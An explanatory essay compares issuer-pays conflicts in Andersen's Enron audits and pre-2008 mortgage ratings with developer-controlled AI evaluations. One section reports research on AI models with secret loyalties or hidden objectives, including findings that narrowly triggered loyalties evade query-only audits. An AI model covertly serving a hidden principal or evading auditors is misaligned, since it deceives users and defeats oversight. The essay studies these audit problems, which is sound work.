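# Issuer-pays conflicts in financial auditing and credit rating, and what they imply for AI auditors paid by developers

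## What is the issuer-pays conflict, and why does it matter for AI audits?

In an audit, a company makes claims about itself, for example that its accounts are accurate, and an outside auditor checks those claims and reports on them. Investors, lenders, regulators and customers rely on the report because the auditor sees company records that they cannot. In most markets the company chooses and pays the auditor, although the audit exists for the benefit of the people who rely on it. Economists and regulators call this arrangement issuer-pays, after the company that issues the shares or bonds. It creates a conflict of interest because an auditor who reports bad news may lose a customer.

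The company pays for practical reasons. Anyone can read a published audit report, so no single investor has much reason to pay for it. The company already holds the records, and it can borrow more cheaply if outsiders trust them. Any alternative to issuer-pays needs another funder, who will have interests too.

In finance, the issuer-pays arrangement mainly covers audit opinions and credit ratings. An audit opinion is a short formal statement, attached to a company's annual accounts, on whether the accounts fairly present its finances under the accounting rules. It gives reasonable assurance, which is less than a guarantee, that the accounts contain no material errors, meaning errors large enough to sway a reader's decision. A credit rating is a grade, with AAA at the top, that expresses a credit rating agency's view of how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. In both cases the reader gets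 a brief verdict and cannot retrace the work behind it, so if the fee has biased the verdict, the reader may find out only when the company or bond fails. That happened to people who relied on Arthur Andersen's approval of the accounts of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001, and to buyers of the AAA mortgage securities that went bad from 2007.

AI developers have also begun to bring in outside evaluators, who test their models or examine their safety practices, for instance to learn whether a model would help someone carry out a cyberattack. An evaluator who reports on the developer's own claims is doing an auditor's job. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, reserve the term "auditing" for rigorous outside checks based on deep access to non-public information, and they think no one yet audits the most advanced AI by that standard. The outside evaluations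 that do exist already have a built-in conflict of interest.

### Five powers over an auditor

A company can hold five separate powers over its auditor: choosing it, paying it, setting its scope and access, dismissing it, and controlling what it publishes. Of these, payment gets most of the attention.

An issuer's ability to choose can bias a finding without any misconduct by the auditor. Suppose three honest agencies, none influenced by its fee, each independently grade a weak bond too high one time in five. An issuer who can see all three grades and use the best one will get a grade that is too high about half the time (1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49). This practice is called opinion shopping, or rating shopping in the case of bonds.

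An auditor paid by its client depends on that client, and the dependence grows with the client's share of the auditor's income. Scope and access limit what the auditor can find. If a company opens the books of only three subsidiaries, an honest auditor may write an accurate report on those three and miss the fraud in the fourth. A company that can dismiss its auditor keeps its influence after hiring, because an auditor who hopes for next year's contract has a reason to worry about this year's findings. If the company can also shelve unfavorable reports, the public sees only the favorable ones and will think too well of the company, even if every auditor was honest.

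The table shows who holds each power in the audit of a US-listed company, an ordinary bond rating, and a typical evaluation of an AI model. The last column follows Brundage and colleagues' account of practice as of December 2025.

| Power | Company audit | Bond rating | AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing | Audit committee (directors from outside management); shareholders usually vote to confirm | The issuer, or the bank that arranges the sale | The developer; taking part is voluntary |
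| Paying | The company | Usually the issuer | Philanthropists, and in some cases the developer |
| Scope and access | Law and professional standards set a minimum; the auditor plans the tests | The agency sets the method; the issuer decides what private information to share | Private contract; most evaluators can only query the model |
| Dismissing | Audit committee; the company must disclose the change | The issuer, by taking later bonds elsewhere | The developer, by withholding later models |
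| Publication | The company must file the opinion with its annual accounts | The agency, though an issuer can often walk away after a preliminary grade | Contract terms, over which the developer has substantial influence |

In company audits, the law has taken several powers away from the managers whose accounts are audited, but the company still pays. AI evaluation is nearly the reverse. Philanthropic money covers part of the cost, so some evaluators don't depend on developers' fees, but the developer decides who gets access, for how long and on what terms. Brundage and colleagues point out that evaluators who want access to the next model may feel pressure to avoid findings that would put it at risk. An evaluator that refuses all company money still has this problem, so "issuer-pays" is a slightly misleading name for the AI version of the conflict. Developers' control over selection and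 access is probably a stronger influence than payment at present, and a reform that changed only who pays would leave that control in place.

### Independence in fact and in appearance

The accounting profession addresses the conflict by requiring auditors to be independent both in fact and in appearance. Independence in fact is a state of mind in which the auditor's own interests don't influence the findings. An auditor is independent in appearance if a reasonable outsider who knew all the circumstances would have no grounds to suspect such influence.

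An auditor can be independent in fact but not in appearance, or the reverse. Someone who owns shares in a client may still judge its accounts honestly, while someone with no shares or relatives there may be privately hoping for a job in its finance department. Since nobody can inspect a state of mind, the rules mostly deal with visible things such as shareholdings, family ties and side contracts. Appearance also matters in itself, because investors can't act on a report they don't believe, even if the auditor was honest.

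For AI auditors, Brundage and colleagues recommend compulsory disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms that stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors. They also want auditors to be free from political as well as commercial influence. In accounting, few investors care how a company's auditor votes, but they might care a good deal if the auditor had to determine whether an AI system used in government secretly favours a particular politician.

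### Secret loyalties

A small group of researchers now treats that possibility as a distinct security problem. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions serve a specific actor, the principal, without the knowledge of operators, auditors or users. The principal could be a hostile state, a company or one of the developer's own executives. According to a companion summary, *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, these loyalties differ in how often they are active (only after a narrow trigger, or in every conversation) and in the range of actions they produce (one fixed output, or whatever would best serve the principal at the time).

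Ambitious secret loyalties remain a forecast. In *AI Integrity*, a think-tank report, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) describe a scale that runs from ideological bias, which is fairly easy to detect, through backdoors, where a trigger phrase sets off harmful behaviour, to secret loyalties. They judge that current models lack the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme for a principal across many situations, but may acquire these abilities in the near future. The closest thing to a public example is ambiguous. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* reports that in July 2025 Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said that nobody intended the behaviour and that it arose from what the model had learned about its own origins.

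The Grok case also points to a problem with loyalty audits, since the developer may be the principal. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), an analysis by the research group Forethought of how a few people could use AI to seize power, rates the leaders of AI projects as the greatest source of risk for secret loyalties, ahead of government officials and foreign adversaries. These leaders can direct the work of building the next model.

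This makes a loyalty audit harder than most other safety tests. When an evaluator looks for a dangerous flaw, the developer usually wants to know about it too, even if it would prefer a quiet fix to a public report. When the developer's chief executive is the suspect, the person who picks the auditor may already know the answer and have a strong reason to hide it. Financial auditors call this fraud, as distinct from error, and Brundage and colleagues note that audits have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud. On their four-level scale of assurance for AI, an auditor can rule out serious deception by the audited company only at the highest level. They consider the top two levels out of reach for now, for both technical and organisational reasons. The conflict also hurts an honest developer, because a clean finding from an auditor it chose itself will not persuade anyone who already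 suspected it.

Two experiments give some idea of what auditors can find, and access made a large difference in both. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a blind auditing game at the company, which is itself an AI developer. One group of researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, and four other teams tried to identify it. The objective was to please the automated graders used in training, so it involved no loyalty to a person. The three teams that had the model and a sample of its training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. Anthropic advises against strong conclusions from a single game with four teams, and real training data may not contain a clear set of documents that explains the fault.

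Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested small open models made loyal to a particular politician. The models favoured the politician in narrow circumstances and otherwise behaved like ordinary assistants. Lamerton and Roger probed them by query alone, using five techniques and collecting thirty responses for each combination of model, technique and level of auditor knowledge. When the auditor did not know the politician's name, none of the loyal models' 3,150 responses revealed the loyalty when checked by hand. Telling the auditor which circumstances triggered it made no difference. When the auditor knew the name, between 0 and 17% of responses revealed the loyalty, depending on the model and technique. A rate of one in ten might be enough for a persistent auditor, but only one who could recognise the loyalty on sight, as the experimenters could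 because they knew what to look for. An automated auditing program that held whole conversations with the models could not reliably distinguish loyal models from untouched ones, even with the name. The samples were small, the models were far weaker than the leading commercial ones, and the study did not test methods that examine a model's internal workings. A check of the training data found planted examples, but most outside evaluators never see training data.

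### The case for a team of rivals

The usual remedy for a conflicted auditor is a neutral one. The rival-faction proposal uses partisan auditors instead, on the grounds that probably nobody is neutral about who controls a powerful AI system. Opposing political groups each name some members of the audit team, every member gets the same access, and the team reports on whether the model favours anyone.

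The argument for letting factions name members of the audit team is that a loyalty audit is most likely to fail by omission, when the auditor never tests for loyalty to someone it would rather not suspect. An auditor hired by the developer has little wish to suspect the developer's chief executive or the politicians he supports. But for almost any principal worth worrying about, some faction would lose badly if the AI were loyal to that principal. Members of that faction want to find the loyalty, will work beyond their contracted hours to do so, and probably know a lot about the suspect's interests. A fee from the developer matters little to them by comparison. The developer also can't quietly replace a difficult member as it could a contractor, because the faction that named him would complain in public.

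The black-box experiment gives this some technical support. Lamerton and Roger suggest that an auditor could verify a loyalty by testing every plausible principal under every plausible condition and comparing the results, but that this soon becomes impractical. Fifty suspects and a hundred conditions make 5,000 combinations, or 100,000 conversations at twenty each, the number they used in their automated audits. Someone therefore has to decide which names to test first. That decision matters because knowing the name was what raised the detection rate above zero, and a team that includes an enemy of every likely suspect would be hard to steer away from a name.

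The proposal could also give audits independence in appearance without requiring any member of the audit team to be neutral. When observers from opposing parties watch the same ballot count and both accept the result, each party's supporters can believe it without trusting the other party's observer. People could accept a clean finding from an audit team of rivals for the same reason.

*Conflict of Interest*, a commentary by Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman for the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, comes close to this reasoning but doesn't propose a team of rivals. It argues that the executive branch of the US government has every incentive to catch a model that favours its developer and none to look for a model that favours the executive branch, so Congress should set up its own evaluator. A team of rivals addresses the same problem by ensuring that, whichever party a model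 might favour, at least one member is not that party and has a motive to look for the loyalty.

The argument for an audit team of rival factions assumes that the factions are opposed on the matter being audited, that they would report their findings honestly, and that someone other than the developer chooses them. Accounting, credit rating and the courts, where opposing sides have long appointed their own experts, offer evidence on how people behave in similar positions. Would such a team remove the conflict of interest that arises when a developer chooses and pays its own auditor, or would it pass that conflict on to the factions and whoever picks them?

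## Why did Arthur Andersen approve Enron's accounts?

Enron was the seventh-largest listed company in the United States when it filed for bankruptcy on 2 December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was then one of the world's five largest accounting firms and had issued an unqualified opinion, meaning one with no reservations, on Enron's accounts for each year from 1998 to 2000. In November 2001 Enron admitted that its accounts had been wrong since 1997. The corrections erased $508 million, nearly a fifth, of the $2.68 billion in net income it had reported for 1997 to 2000, and added more than $500 million of debt to each year's balance sheet.

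Much of the evidence comes from two inquiries. *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002) gives the findings of a special committee of Enron's own board. The committee took its accounting advice from Deloitte & Touche, a competitor of Andersen, and saw few of Andersen's working papers, so its criticism of Andersen needs checking against other evidence. *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2002) draws on more than a million pages of subpoenaed documents, including Andersen's internal papers.

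### How a Raptor hid a loss

Enron did much of its misleading accounting through special purpose entities, which are companies or partnerships set up for a particular deal. The rules of the time let Enron treat such an entity as an outsider, and leave its debts off Enron's balance sheet, if an independent owner controlled the entity and kept an investment worth at least 3% of the entity's assets at risk throughout.

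The entities that mattered most in 2001 were four vehicles called the Raptors. Enron owned stakes in other companies and carried many of them at market value, so a fall in their price reduced its reported profit. A company in that position can buy a hedge, paying an outsider to bear the loss if the price falls. The Raptors imitated a hedge as follows:

1. Enron set up an entity and funded it mainly with its own shares, or with contracts for their delivery.
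2. LJM2, an investment partnership run by Enron's chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, put in $30 million to serve as the independent 3%.
3. LJM2 was due to get about $40 million back within six months, so its own money was out of danger early on.
4. The entity signed contracts promising to pay Enron if certain of Enron's investments lost value.
5. When they did lose value, Enron recorded the promised payment as a gain, which cancelled the loss.

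Suppose one of Enron's stakes fell from $100 million to $60 million. The loss would have cut Enron's profit by $40 million, but under its contract with the Raptor, Enron also recorded a $40 million claim, which left reported profit unchanged. The Raptor could pay only out of Enron shares, so Enron had insured itself. Powers and colleagues call this an "accounting" hedge because it moved no economic risk to anyone else. In the last two quarters of 2000, the Raptors accounted for $532 million of the $650 million in pre-tax earnings that Enron reported.

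The arrangement could work only while Enron's share price held up. In late 2000 and early 2001 both the shares and the investments fell, and two of the Raptors could no longer cover what they owed. Enron avoided a charge of more than $500 million by moving over $800 million of contracts for its own shares into the Raptors just before the quarter ended. It closed the Raptors in September 2001. On 16 October it announced a $544 million after-tax charge and a $1.2 billion cut in shareholders' equity, the value on paper of the owners' stake after debts. It filed for bankruptcy less than seven weeks later.

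### What Andersen knew

Andersen's accountants helped design the Raptors, and the firm billed Enron about $1.3 million for that work. It billed $5.7 million, on top of its audit fees, for advice on the Fastow partnerships and an older entity called Chewco. Andersen then audited accounts that depended on that advice.

Andersen may have been deceived about Chewco. Chewco failed the 3% test from its creation in 1997, so Enron should have shown the debts of a large partnership on its own balance sheet. The Los Angeles Times (2002) reported on a memo in which an Andersen partner wrote that the auditors understood the problem only in November 2001, when lawyers for the special committee gave them a December 1997 letter about the deal. Powers and colleagues could not establish whether carelessness or something worse caused the error. An auditor with no financial interest in Enron might have missed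 the problem too.

Ignorance is a much weaker explanation for the rest. On 7 February 1999 David Duncan, the partner in charge of the Enron audit, briefed the audit committee of Enron's board. He had written by hand in his talking points that Andersen was "on board with all of these" practices, "but many push limits", and that others could take a different view. A lawyer for Duncan's colleague Thomas Bauer later confirmed that Duncan had conveyed this at the meeting. The audit committee's chairman, Robert Jaedicke, testified that he did not recall hearing that the accounting pushed limits, and that when directors asked Andersen's partners how they felt about the transactions, the partners usually said they were comfortable. Andersen did not ask Enron to change anything. In its own client reviews for 1999 and 2000, it put Enron in the "Maximum" risk category and listed "Form over substance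 transactions" among the reasons.

Investors saw none of this. Andersen gave Enron the same unqualified opinion it would have given a company with simple, cautious accounts. In 2008 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brought a civil case against Duncan. It alleged that he was reckless in not knowing that the opinions he signed for 1998 to 2000 were materially false, and that he had failed to ensure a proper audit of the Raptors (*Litigation Release No. 20441*, 2008). Duncan settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court ruled on them.

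Enron's directors and Andersen have blamed each other. The directors told the Senate subcommittee that they had relied on Andersen's assurances. In a February statement, Andersen (2002) stressed that the company prepares the accounts and the auditor only gives an opinion on them, and that the directors had waived Enron's ethics rules so that Fastow could run the partnerships. Both points are accurate, but neither explains why Andersen gave a clean opinion.

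### The fee, the meeting and the critic

In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $52 million, of which about $25 million was for the audit and about $27 million for consulting and other work. Congress restricted auditors from doing such additional work for their audit clients in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Andersen also handled much of Enron's internal auditing, the checking that a company normally does for itself. Jaedicke considered this closeness a benefit because Andersen could advise on complicated deals from the start, but three governance experts who testified to the subcommittee were appalled by it.

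On 5 February 2001, fourteen senior Andersen partners met to decide whether to keep Enron as a client. One of them, Michael Jones, summarised the discussion in an e-mail the next day. The partners talked about Fastow's conflict of interest, how much he earned from the partnerships, and whether Enron disclosed enough about them. According to the Los Angeles Times (2002), they also estimated that Enron's payments could reach $100 million a year and asked whether the amount alone might make Andersen look dependent. They decided that the amount was acceptable "as long as the nature of the services was not an issue", and kept the client.

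A week later Duncan told Enron's audit committee that Andersen had reviewed the disclosures about the partnerships and would issue an unqualified opinion. Directors said nobody told them about the partners' misgivings. The February meeting is strong evidence that Andersen's leaders recognised the risk, but weaker evidence that they sold their approval, because they may have believed, as Jones wrote, that they had the right people and processes to manage it.

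Carl Bass belonged to Andersen's Professional Standards Group, an internal unit that advised audit teams on difficult accounting questions. He had objected to Enron's accounting since 1999, including a $50 million gain that Enron wanted to record on a video-on-demand venture with Blockbuster. In 1999 Andersen took him off the audit of an Enron subsidiary because, he testified, Enron found him "too rule-oriented".

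In early 2001 Enron wanted to pool the results of the four Raptors so that the two healthy ones could cover the losses of the other two. Bass and a colleague, John Stewart, concluded that the rules did not allow it. Duncan's team disregarded their advice, Fox News reported from Andersen's 2002 trial. The team later approved a different method, which Bass also opposed because he thought it was no "substantive fix". Some of the team's memos recorded him as agreeing with parts of the Raptor accounting that he had opposed, and the Houston auditors corrected them only in autumn 2001.

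Enron complained about Bass in March 2001. "Client sees need to replace Carl", an Andersen executive wrote in notes that a congressional committee released and Fox News quoted. Duncan told Bass that he had appealed to Enron on Bass's behalf, but that Enron's chief accounting officer, Richard Causey, would not change his mind. The Professional Standards Group then took Bass off Enron matters. Bass wrote that he had never raised his objections with Enron and did not understand how its managers knew that the audit team had consulted him. Presumably someone on the audit team had told Enron that Bass was the one objecting.

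So Enron used its power to choose its auditor without dismissing Andersen. It kept the firm's name on the accounts and had the most inconvenient person removed. The episode also shows that disagreement inside an audit team does little to help outsiders if the dissenter can't reach them. Bass had the expertise, saw the relevant transactions and was right about the Raptors, as Andersen concluded that autumn. But his objections went to colleagues who were free to overrule him, and investors read only the opinion that Duncan signed.

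Bass's own record is disputed. The Texas State Board of Public Accountancy's *Texas Board Seeks Disciplinary Action Against Seven Accountants Involved in Enron Case* (2005) named him among the accountants it wanted to discipline over their work on the Enron audits. The board later stripped him and Bauer of their licences, and the two were still fighting the decision nearly ten years after Enron's collapse (AP, *Accountants, Texas Board Still at Odds Over Enron*). This dispute doesn't undermine the e-mails and trial testimony about the Raptors, but that evidence doesn't show that he was blameless in everything else Andersen did for Enron.

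### Why one client mattered so much

Andersen could have survived comfortably without the $52 million a year that Enron paid it, since its revenue ran to billions of dollars. It had far more to lose from a scandal, because its other clients were paying for an opinion that outsiders would believe. If Andersen had acted as a single decision-maker, it should have sided with Bass, so Enron's fees alone don't explain the approval.

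Enron was a much bigger client for Andersen's Houston office than for the firm as a whole. Bass testified that it was the office's largest engagement. Stephen Goddard, who ran the office, had led the Enron team before Duncan, so the natural person to question Duncan's judgments had a history with the same client. Duncan's career depended on Enron. He became lead partner on the account in 1997, before he was forty, and his team had its own offices in Enron's headquarters. Another Houston partner testified that Duncan's team often went on golf and ski trips with Enron executives. Duncan also kept track of the Andersen staff who had moved to Enron, and helped Enron oppose an SEC plan to limit the services that auditors could sell.

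Duncan's rewards are the best available indication of how Andersen judged his work. He testified that he earned about $700,000 in 2001. *Key Enron Auditor to Take Stand* (Los Angeles Times, 2002) reports testimony that Andersen had raised his partnership stake that year, adding an estimated $150,000 to his annual pay. The chief executive also appointed him to an advisory council of about twenty partners. All this came after Andersen had twice rated Enron a maximum risk. Losing Enron would have cost the firm a small part of its income, but Duncan might have lost most of what he had built. Partners across the firm would share the losses from a bad audit, perhaps not for years.

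This account fits the evidence better than the simple one, but it understates the head office's responsibility. Partners from Andersen's Chicago headquarters took part in the February meeting, and they had in mind a fee nearly twice what Enron was then paying. The Professional Standards Group could advise Duncan but evidently could not stop him, and Andersen had chosen to run the firm that way. The SEC had also been investigating the accounts of two other Andersen clients, Waste Management and Sunbeam. Some of the testimony has to be discounted, because Andersen had an interest in blaming everything on one reckless partner, and Duncan was cooperating with prosecutors.

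### Shredding, conviction and reversal

On 12 October 2001, Nancy Temple, a lawyer at Andersen, sent a reminder of the firm's document policy, which called for destroying papers not needed to support an audit's conclusions. Enron announced its losses four days later, and on 22 October it disclosed that the SEC was asking questions. Duncan's team then began destroying documents in earnest. The charge in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America against David Duncan* (2002) covers the period from 23 October to 9 November. According to the magazine CFO, Temple wrote to the auditors on 10 November to tell them to keep everything. She told Congress that she had not instructed Duncan to shred anything.

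Duncan pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice in April 2002 and testified against the firm. The Los Angeles Times' *Andersen Auditor Details Shredding of Enron Papers* quotes him as saying he told staff to follow the document policy knowing they would destroy records. Other Andersen partners who received the reminder testified that they read it as advice to preserve what mattered.

In March 2002 prosecutors indicted the whole firm on one count of obstruction. The basic fine was at most $500,000, about half of what Enron paid Andersen in a week, but a convicted firm could not go on auditing public companies. A jury found Andersen guilty that June after a six-week trial (Brickey 2003, *Andersen's Fall from Grace*), and by the end of August the firm had given up auditing public companies. In May 2005, when almost nothing was left of the firm, the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction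 because the trial judge's instructions had let the jury convict without finding that Andersen's people knew they were doing wrong. A court later let Duncan withdraw his plea.

The conviction and its reversal are both poor evidence about the audits. The jury decided whether Andersen had obstructed an investigation, and the Supreme Court decided whether the judge had explained that crime correctly. Morrison (2004), in *Rush to judgment*, argues that the facts never supported the theory on which the government and the public destroyed Andersen. She has a point about the speed, since the firm collapsed before anyone had tested its audit work in court. But Andersen's own risk ratings and its treatment of Bass reflect badly on the firm whether or not the shredding was a crime.

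Andersen's fall also let economists study how an auditor's reputation affects its clients' share prices. If investors trust a company's accounts partly because of who audited them, a scandal at the auditor should lower the share prices of its other clients. Chaney and Philipich (2002), in *Shredded Reputation*, attribute falls in other Andersen clients' share prices to the damage to Andersen's reputation. Nelson, Price and Rountree (2008) argue that other influences on those prices confound this interpretation. For example, Houston companies are often energy companies, so a bad week for energy shares would look much like a loss of faith in Andersen's Houston office.

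The disagreement bears on the usual defence of issuer-pays, which is that no sensible auditor would risk its reputation for one client. If Nelson and colleagues are right, share prices give little sign that investors valued Andersen's reputation, and an auditor may have less to lose than that defence assumes. If Chaney and Philipich are right, the penalty was real, but much of it fell on shareholders of companies that had nothing to do with Enron, and it came a year or more after Duncan had signed off on Enron's accounts.

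## Why did rating agencies give top grades to mortgage securities before 2008?

Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), the two largest credit rating agencies, gave AAA grades to a vast number of mortgage securities and, from July 2007, cut most of those grades to junk, meaning bonds with a substantial risk of default. This happened even though the usual defence of issuer-pays, that no sensible judge would risk its reputation for one client, should apply best to rating agencies, which have little to sell except their credibility. One explanation is that the banks that sold the securities paid the agencies' fees. Another is that the agencies misjudged the housing market, as almost everyone else did. Both are probably partly right, and it is hard to say how much of the misjudgment the fees caused.

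### From selling manuals to charging issuers

In 1909 John Moody published the first bond ratings, which covered railroad bonds, and sold them to investors. By 1924 three competitors, including the firms that later merged into S&P, were also selling manuals of ratings. Around 1970 the agencies began charging issuers instead.

Whalen (2016), in *The Issuer-Pays Model*, an undergraduate thesis that relies on published histories of the industry, argues that photocopiers led rating agencies to charge issuers instead of investors. Once investors could cheaply copy and share ratings, fewer of them needed to buy the agencies' manuals. Xu, Stinchcombe and Whinston (2013), in *Buying Truth in a Competitive Market*, give the same explanation but qualify it with "perhaps".

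Cheap copying explains why investors stopped paying for ratings, but not why issuers agreed to pay instead. Government rules probably helped persuade them. In 1936 the Comptroller of the Currency, a US banking regulator, barred banks from buying "speculative" bonds, roughly those now graded BB or lower, so issuers without a good rating could no longer sell to banks. In 1975 the SEC tied the capital that securities dealers had to hold to ratings from a short list of recognised agencies, at first Moody's, S&P and Fitch. Issuers then almost needed a rating from one of the three to sell their bonds.

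The timing makes it unlikely that these rules caused the switch from investors paying to issuers paying. Investors kept paying for more than thirty years after the 1936 rule, and the switch had already begun before the 1975 rule. The rules better explain why issuers kept paying and why so few competitors appeared. The SEC's list still had only four agencies in 2003. Economists have since treated the switch as a natural experiment on how ratings depend on who pays for them.

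Issuers had been paying for ratings for about three decades before the mortgage disaster. Xu and colleagues think the switch to issuer payment might have been harmless if power had not moved towards issuers in the 1990s. Issuers began to sell new and complicated securities that agencies were more likely to disagree about. The agencies published their criteria, which let issuers design securities to meet them. Issuers also offered the agencies consulting contracts and hired away analysts at much higher salaries.

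Xu and colleagues compare the agencies with Underwriters Laboratories, which tests the safety of electrical goods. Insurance companies funded it until 1935, when it began charging the manufacturers whose products it tested. The manufacturers never gained much power over it. It was nearly a monopoly, so a manufacturer that disliked a result had nowhere else to go, although Xu and colleagues say its culture may also have protected it from manufacturers' influence. If the monopoly was the reason, charging the companies being judged does the most harm when they can take their business elsewhere.

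### How a pool of mortgages becomes mostly AAA

A residential mortgage-backed security (RMBS) is a bond that pays investors out of the monthly payments on a pool of home loans. The investment bank that arranges the deal divides the bond into ranked slices called tranches. When borrowers default, the lowest tranche takes the losses first, and each higher tranche loses money only after the one below it has lost everything. Investors in the lower tranches earn more interest for taking more risk. The top tranche can be safer than any loan in the pool because all the other tranches absorb losses before it does.

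The size of the AAA tranche depends on how many loans might default together. For example, a pool might hold 100 loans of $100,000 each, $10 million in all. Each loan has a 10% chance of default, and a default costs half the loan. Suppose a tranche earns AAA if its chance of losing any money is below one in a thousand.

Suppose first that the defaults are independent, like coin tosses. About ten loans will default, and the chance that more than 20 will is about 0.08%. Twenty defaults would cost $1 million, so $1 million of lower tranches is enough protection, and the bank can sell the other $9 million as AAA.

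If there is instead a one-in-five chance of a housing slump in which 30% of the loans default, and 5% default otherwise, the average default rate is still 10%. But the lower tranches must now be able to absorb 42 defaults, or $2.1 million, to keep the chance of a loss above them below one in a thousand.

| | Independent defaults | Possible shared slump |
|---|---|---|
| Average default rate | 10% | 10% |
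| Protection needed below the AAA tranche | $1.0 million | $2.1 million |
| Largest AAA tranche | $9.0 million | $7.9 million |
| Chance that a $9 million top tranche loses money | 0.08% | about 20% |

An analyst who wrongly assumes independence would therefore give AAA to a tranche with a one-in-five chance of a loss. The average default rate would look right, and nobody would notice the mistake until house prices fell. Real models allowed for some shared risk, but the agencies had to judge how much. Before the crisis, 80 to 95% of a typical deal received AAA, even when the pool held subprime loans (made to borrowers with poor credit records) or Alt-A loans (a grade between subprime and prime).

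The lower tranches were hard to sell, so banks repackaged them into collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which are securities backed by a pool of other debts, in this case mostly BBB tranches from many mortgage deals. In *The CDO Machine*, a chapter of the final report of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, a Credit Suisse banker recalls that nobody wanted the BBB tranches, "So we created the investor." Banks divided each CDO into tranches as well, and the agencies rated most of each CDO AAA.

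That second step depended even more on the assumption about shared defaults. Suppose a CDO holds 100 BBB tranches from different pools, each with a 5% chance of losing everything. If they fail independently, the chance that more than 13 fail is about 0.05%, and the top 87% of the CDO can be rated AAA by the standard above. If a national slump would make all 100 fail together, the whole CDO has a 5% chance of failing, so its top 87% is no safer than the BBB tranches it holds.

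The agencies accepted the banks' argument that pooling tranches from around the country gave real diversification, but the pools had much in common. *Credit Rating Crisis* (2009), a study of the loans and bonds behind CDOs, found that on average 70% of a CDO's holdings were mortgage or home equity securities and another 19% were pieces of other CDOs backed by housing. About three-quarters of the CDOs consisted of mortgages made in 2005 and 2006.

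CDOs also drove out buyers who had examined the mortgages themselves, such as the insurance companies that guaranteed earlier mortgage bonds and analysed each deal. CDO managers earned fees on the amount of assets they held, and they outbid these buyers for BBB tranches. Wing Chau, one of the largest managers, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that he relied on the rating agencies. The ratings therefore became more important as fewer people checked them.

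### Previewing a grade and taking the deal elsewhere

A bank arranging a mortgage security could design it to fit a rating agency's published criteria and ask the agency for a preliminary view. If the AAA tranche came out too small, the bank could swap some of the loans, resize the tranches and ask again. If the agency still would not agree, the bank could take the deal to another agency, and investors would see only the grade that the bank had accepted.

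Xu and colleagues compare designing such a deal to linear programming, a standard method for finding the most profitable mix of ingredients within fixed limits. If an agency's criteria looked at borrowers' average credit score, a bank could meet the required average by balancing many very weak borrowers with a few excellent ones, leaving the pool full of people likely to default.

Small differences between agencies' ratings were worth a lot of money to issuers. If one agency would rate 80% of a $1 billion deal AAA and another would rate 85% AAA, choosing the second turns $50 million of lower-grade bonds into AAA. If buyers of lower-grade bonds demand an extra 1.5 percentage points of interest, that choice saves the issuer $750,000 a year. Xu and colleagues cite a 2009 model by Skreta and Veldkamp in which shopping for ratings is most profitable for complex securities, because honest agencies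 disagree most about them.

The agencies knew that strict criteria could lose them business. In 2010, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations released a May 2004 S&P email about the Japanese bank Mizuho: "We just lost a huge Mizuho RMBS [residential mortgage-backed securities] deal to Moody's". The writer blamed S&P's criteria and considered the loss much more serious than losing "one or even several deals" for that reason.

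An agency that relaxes its criteria after losing business is catering to issuers. Rating shopping can inflate grades even when every agency is honest, but an agency that caters changes its own judgment to keep business. Requiring every preliminary grade to be made public would expose shopping but do much less about catering, because the agency would have adjusted its grade before giving it.

The evidence on whether ratings shopping or lenient agencies inflated the mortgage ratings is mixed. *Credit Rating Crisis* found that tranches with a single rater were more likely to be downgraded later. Shopping would produce this pattern, since a bank that could persuade only one agency would publish only that agency's grade. But according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, most CDOs had ratings from at least two agencies, whose views "tended to be in sync". Shopping can't easily explain all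 of the inflation when most deals carry two similar grades. The agreement is equally consistent with agencies matching each other's leniency and with agencies making the same honest mistake.

### What the official inquiries found

The SEC published its *Summary Report of Issues Identified in the Commission Staff's Examinations* in July 2008, after ten months of work. The staff found shortcomings in the rating process at every agency they examined, and all of the agencies agreed to make broad reforms. The staff's judgment was limited because the worst losses on the securities were still to come.

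The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*, a preliminary staff report, calculates that Moody's rated $4.7 trillion of residential mortgage-backed securities and $736 billion of collateralized debt obligations between 2000 and 2007. At an April 2010 hearing of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, its chairman, Carl Levin, presented figures showing that the three largest agencies' combined annual revenue grew from less than $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007. Most of the increase came from rating complex securities.

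*Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, the subcommittee's April 2011 report, found that Moody's and S&P had each rated more than 10,000 RMBS in 2006 and 2007 and downgraded a substantial number within a year. In July 2007 they cut hundreds of subprime securities in a few days. In one day in January 2008, S&P downgraded or put on watch more than 6,300 RMBS and 1,900 CDOs. By June 2009, according to Whalen, S&P had downgraded 90% of the mortgage-backed CDOs it had rated AAA between 2005 and 2007.

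Some investors are allowed to hold only bonds above a certain grade, so when the agencies downgraded thousands of bonds together, these investors had to sell immediately. The subcommittee blamed the mass downgrades for the collapse of the market in mortgage securities, and HousingWire quoted its conclusion that "inaccurate triple-A credit ratings" were "a key cause of the financial crisis". An agency that knows a downgrade can do such damage has a reason to delay it, even for a bond whose fee it has already collected.

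The subcommittee argued that accurate ratings would have discouraged investors, slowed the creation of new securities and so reduced the agencies' profits. It found that analysts at Moody's and S&P had known for years about riskier loans and looser lending standards. According to Insurance Journal (2011), internal documents the subcommittee released showed that the agencies did not act on their own warnings about the mortgage market.

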